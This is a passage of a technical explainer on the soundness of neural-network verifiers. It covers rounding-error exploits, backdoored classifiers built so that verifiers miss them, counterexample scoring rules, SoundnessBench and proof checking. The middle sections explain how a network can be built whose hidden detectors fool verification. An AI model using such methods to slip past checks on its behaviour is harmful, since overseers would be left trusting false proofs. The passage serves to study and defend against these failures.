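Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, using five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch for each image, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, 16 for digits and 66 for photographs, they found an input that contradicted MIPVerify's proof. This happened at least once with every implementation on each dataset. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. The other 238 cases don't show that the verdicts were right, since many searches failed only because MIPVerify timed out before finding an input close enough to the edge.

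Looser bounds were harder to exploit. CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. They set one neuron's bias so that, in real arithmetic, the neuron comes right up to its activation threshold without crossing it. Rounding errors push it over the threshold, and later layers can multiply its tiny output by 10 million.

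A safety margin does not guarantee that a robustness claim is true, because someone who controls the weights can make the effect of rounding as large as they like. For example, a user might prove robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, but rounding could still make that claim false.

### Soundness for the deployed network

Some verifiers account for their own rounding, and a few already did when Jia and Rinard wrote their paper. PyRAT, for example, has a mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact real result. Lemesle and colleagues explain that this mode works only on a CPU and that users can turn it off for speed. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition, so its verdicts there may not have this guarantee.

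Even with this mode on, the proof applies to the network computed in real arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this "theoretical soundness" and distinguishes it from "practical soundness", which requires the bounds to contain whatever the deployed program computes.

To show the difference, they added backdoors to a digit classifier. Each backdoor has a detector that computes a sum such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and changes the classifier's answers depending on the result. One of their networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was 0.11% accurate when PyTorch processed images one at a time on a GPU and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in groups of ten, because the group size changed the order of the additions. Every verifier they tested missed some of these backdoors. They did not test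 PyRAT, but proved that the problem affects interval and zonotope methods in general, including those that round outwards.

Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, but these are hard to find out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that an ONNX file doesn't describe the implementation in enough detail, and that the few studies at the implementation level usually verify a C program instead. Declaring a tensor as `float32` in VNN-LIB 2.0 specifies the number format but not the order of the additions. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

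Each attack needed either an input chosen to lie at the edge of a property or a network built to deceive the verifier. If the network comes from a trusted source, the main risk is a query that the verifier decides by a tiny margin. An unsat verdict over the real numbers is not enough to rule out a violation in floating-point arithmetic when the network comes from an untrusted source.

### When a near miss counts as a counterexample

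Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Take the example network with this query:

```
0       ≤ x0 ≤ 1
0.00005 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5
y0 ≥ 1
```

The largest value of y0 in this region is 0.99995, at (1, 0.00005), so the query is unsat. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small fixed amount. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, (1, 0) would count as a counterexample, because x1 is only 0.00005 too low and y0 is exactly 1. The tolerance in effect replaces the query with a different one, which is sat.

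In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They run each submitted input through the ONNX file themselves and compare the outputs with the query. They do this on a CPU with version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing such files. If the outputs meet every condition exactly, the counterexample is correct. If they miss by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its 10 points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool that answered unsat.

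| Input returned for the query above | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x1 is outside the region | −150 |
| (1, 0.00006) | y0 is 0.99994, within the tolerance | 10 |
| (1, 0.001) | y0 is 0.999, outside the tolerance | −150 |

A tool that answers unsat here also receives 10 points, even if another tool submits (1, 0.00006). If the query instead covers the whole unit square, (1, 0) is a fully correct counterexample to y0 < 1, and a tool that answers unsat loses 150 points.

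The organisers kept the tolerance on outputs because they didn't want to penalise tools for rounding differences. Verifiers and ONNX Runtime may add numbers in different orders, so a counterexample that is valid in one program's arithmetic can narrowly fail in the other's.

The reference run also rounds, however. Suppose the lower bound on x1 is 0.00000001 instead of 0.00005. The query is still unsat over the real numbers. At (1, 0.00000002), y0 is 0.99999998 in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. Under the 2026 rule this is a fully correct counterexample, and a tool that had proved the query unsat over the real numbers would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases can depend on numerical details and call the rule a compromise. The rule does make the decision reproducible. Users can mostly avoid the problem by adding a margin, such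 as y0 ≥ 1.001, as they would to replace a strict comparison.

### Testing verifiers on queries with known answers

For most benchmarks, nobody knows the right verdicts in advance. The competition requires a tool that answers sat to prove it with a counterexample, and treats an unsat answer as correct unless some tool produces a valid one.

This rule can let wrong answers through. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou answered unsat to every query on the vision-transformer benchmark ViT in 2023 and no tool found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's perfect score on ViT in 2026 is also weak evidence that its answers were correct, because a program that always printed "unsat" would have received the same score.

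Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of queries with planted counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these queries must have a bug. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because most verifiers search for one before attempting a proof, and a quick sat answer would leave the proof method untested.

The benchmark's small networks were trained on random data with two opposing goals. Each network should give the wrong class by a small margin at each planted input and resist attacks everywhere else in the region. During training, each network was attacked repeatedly, and the 300 most recent attacks on each example were kept so that the network didn't forget how to resist the earlier ones. Much stronger attacks were then run, and every planted counterexample they found was discarded, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks where this was measured,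 a change of less than 0.001 per input was enough on average to turn a counterexample back into a correctly classified input. The benchmark also contains ordinary queries, so verifier developers can't assume that every answer is sat.

The tests exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims about two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average. One of these networks had nine hidden counterexamples, and both tools claimed proofs for all nine queries when they split on neurons.
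- The 2023 version of Marabou claimed proofs for all 10 queries on a network with tanh activations and for 19 of 20 on vision transformers.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supported the vision transformers.

The first bug was in auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used. The library calculated bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong, without warning, when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. The bug shows that two verifiers that share code can make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from the way it works with part of Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

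The competition uses its own versions of SoundnessBench. All instances in the 2025 version were sat, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools returned unsat on 14 of them without contradiction. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and returned one incorrect answer. NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples and returned eight incorrect answers.

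Edoardo Manino already knew the right verdict for each logical formula in the SAT ReLU benchmark, so the benchmark can reveal false answers of both kinds without a second verifier. In 2026, SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results on it and CORA had one. The organisers did not yet use the known verdicts for scoring, but plan to explore this.

These benchmarks can only find errors in the parts of a verifier that they exercise. For example, SAT ReLU consists of networks with a single hidden layer, so it would never have revealed the average-pooling bug. ACT's developers use a different test inside the tool, running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value lies within the bounds ACT has computed. A value outside the bounds proves that they are wrong, whatever the final verdict.

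### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
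| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers combine false unsat answers with sat answers that came without a valid counterexample. Users can detect a bad counterexample by running the network, but they have no such check for a false unsat answer.

Most of Agate's errors seem to be of the less dangerous kind, caused by the counterexample bug that Shriver has since fixed. Agate's 661 incorrect results on safeNLP fit this explanation, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 662 counterexamples there. The NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN teams do not explain their errors in the competition report.

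NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP queries but scored zero on that benchmark, because 86 penalties of 150 points each outweighed its 963 correct answers. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 penalized cases, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

SobolBox is designed to answer unsat without a proof when the range of outputs it has found by sampling and searching contains no violation. This range lies inside the true range, but a proof needs a range that contains the true one. If the highest y0 SobolBox found on the unit square were 0.98, it could answer unsat to y0 ≥ 0.99 and miss the counterexample at the corner (1, 0). Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They still earned full points wherever no other tool found a counterexample. With 10 points for a right answer and −150 for a wrong one, guessing unsat gains points on average if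 more than about 94% of the guesses are scored as right.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A user can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an unsat answer is a claim about every input in the region. Without further evidence, the user has to trust the whole verifier, including any optimiser it calls. A proof-producing verifier also outputs a proof that no counterexample exists, which a much simpler program can check.

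Marabou's proofs are trees. Each branching point divides the query into cases, usually by whether a ReLU's input is positive, and each leaf shows that one case is impossible. For the query y0 ≥ 0.9 and y1 ≥ 1.3 on the unit square, the tree needs one branching point and two leaves. The leaf for x0 ≥ x1 contains these weights:

```
1 ×  (x0 − x1 ≥ 0.9)     from y0 ≥ 0.9
1 ×  (x0 + x1 ≥ 1.3)     from y1 ≥ 1.3
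2 ×  (    −x0 ≥ −1 )     from x0 ≤ 1
-------------------------------------
              0 ≥ 0.2
```

The last line is false, so this case has no solution. The other leaf is the same with x0 and x1 exchanged. The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything and repeats the additions. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the weights. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced the method, notes that checking requires no division, which makes it numerically more stable than the search. If rounding errors cause Marabou to return a wrong unsat, the check fails at some leaf and the user receives a warning.

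Proofs can be very large. A counterexample for the digit classifier is a list of 784 numbers, whereas the size of a proof depends on how often Marabou had to split. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This problem is not specific to Marabou, because if any method always produced short unsat proofs, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which may be false.

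*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that shrink proofs by deleting facts the verifier learned during its search but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, on top of the time needed to produce the proof.

The checker has to be correct too. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so it could in principle make rounding errors of its own. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, and its developers can prove the program itself correct, though they had only started to do so.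 It is slower than the C++ version.

NeuralSAT can produce proofs in a different way, using its records of which choices caused each contradiction. It needs these records to learn rules from contradictions. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that they already amount to an unsat proof, which NeuralSAT should be able to export "with minimal overhead", but the paper does not measure that overhead. The team has since published a paper on generating and checking proofs.

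The simple check at Marabou's leaves works because every case is linear. It suits networks with ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions, and queries with linear conditions, including mixed constraints and combinations of "and" and "or". No list of weights can exactly refute a leaf that still contains y0 · y0 > y1. The verifier would have to add linear bounds on the square, and the checker would have to confirm that they are valid. Proof formats also don't transfer easily between verifiers, because each depends on how its verifier searches. The 2026 competition did not ask for proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them for unsat answers a longer-term goal.

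A proof checked in exact arithmetic rules out bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it still applies only to the network computed over the real numbers. A classifier with one of the hidden detectors that Szász and colleagues built could have a valid proof of robustness and still misclassify almost every image when run in 32-bit arithmetic.
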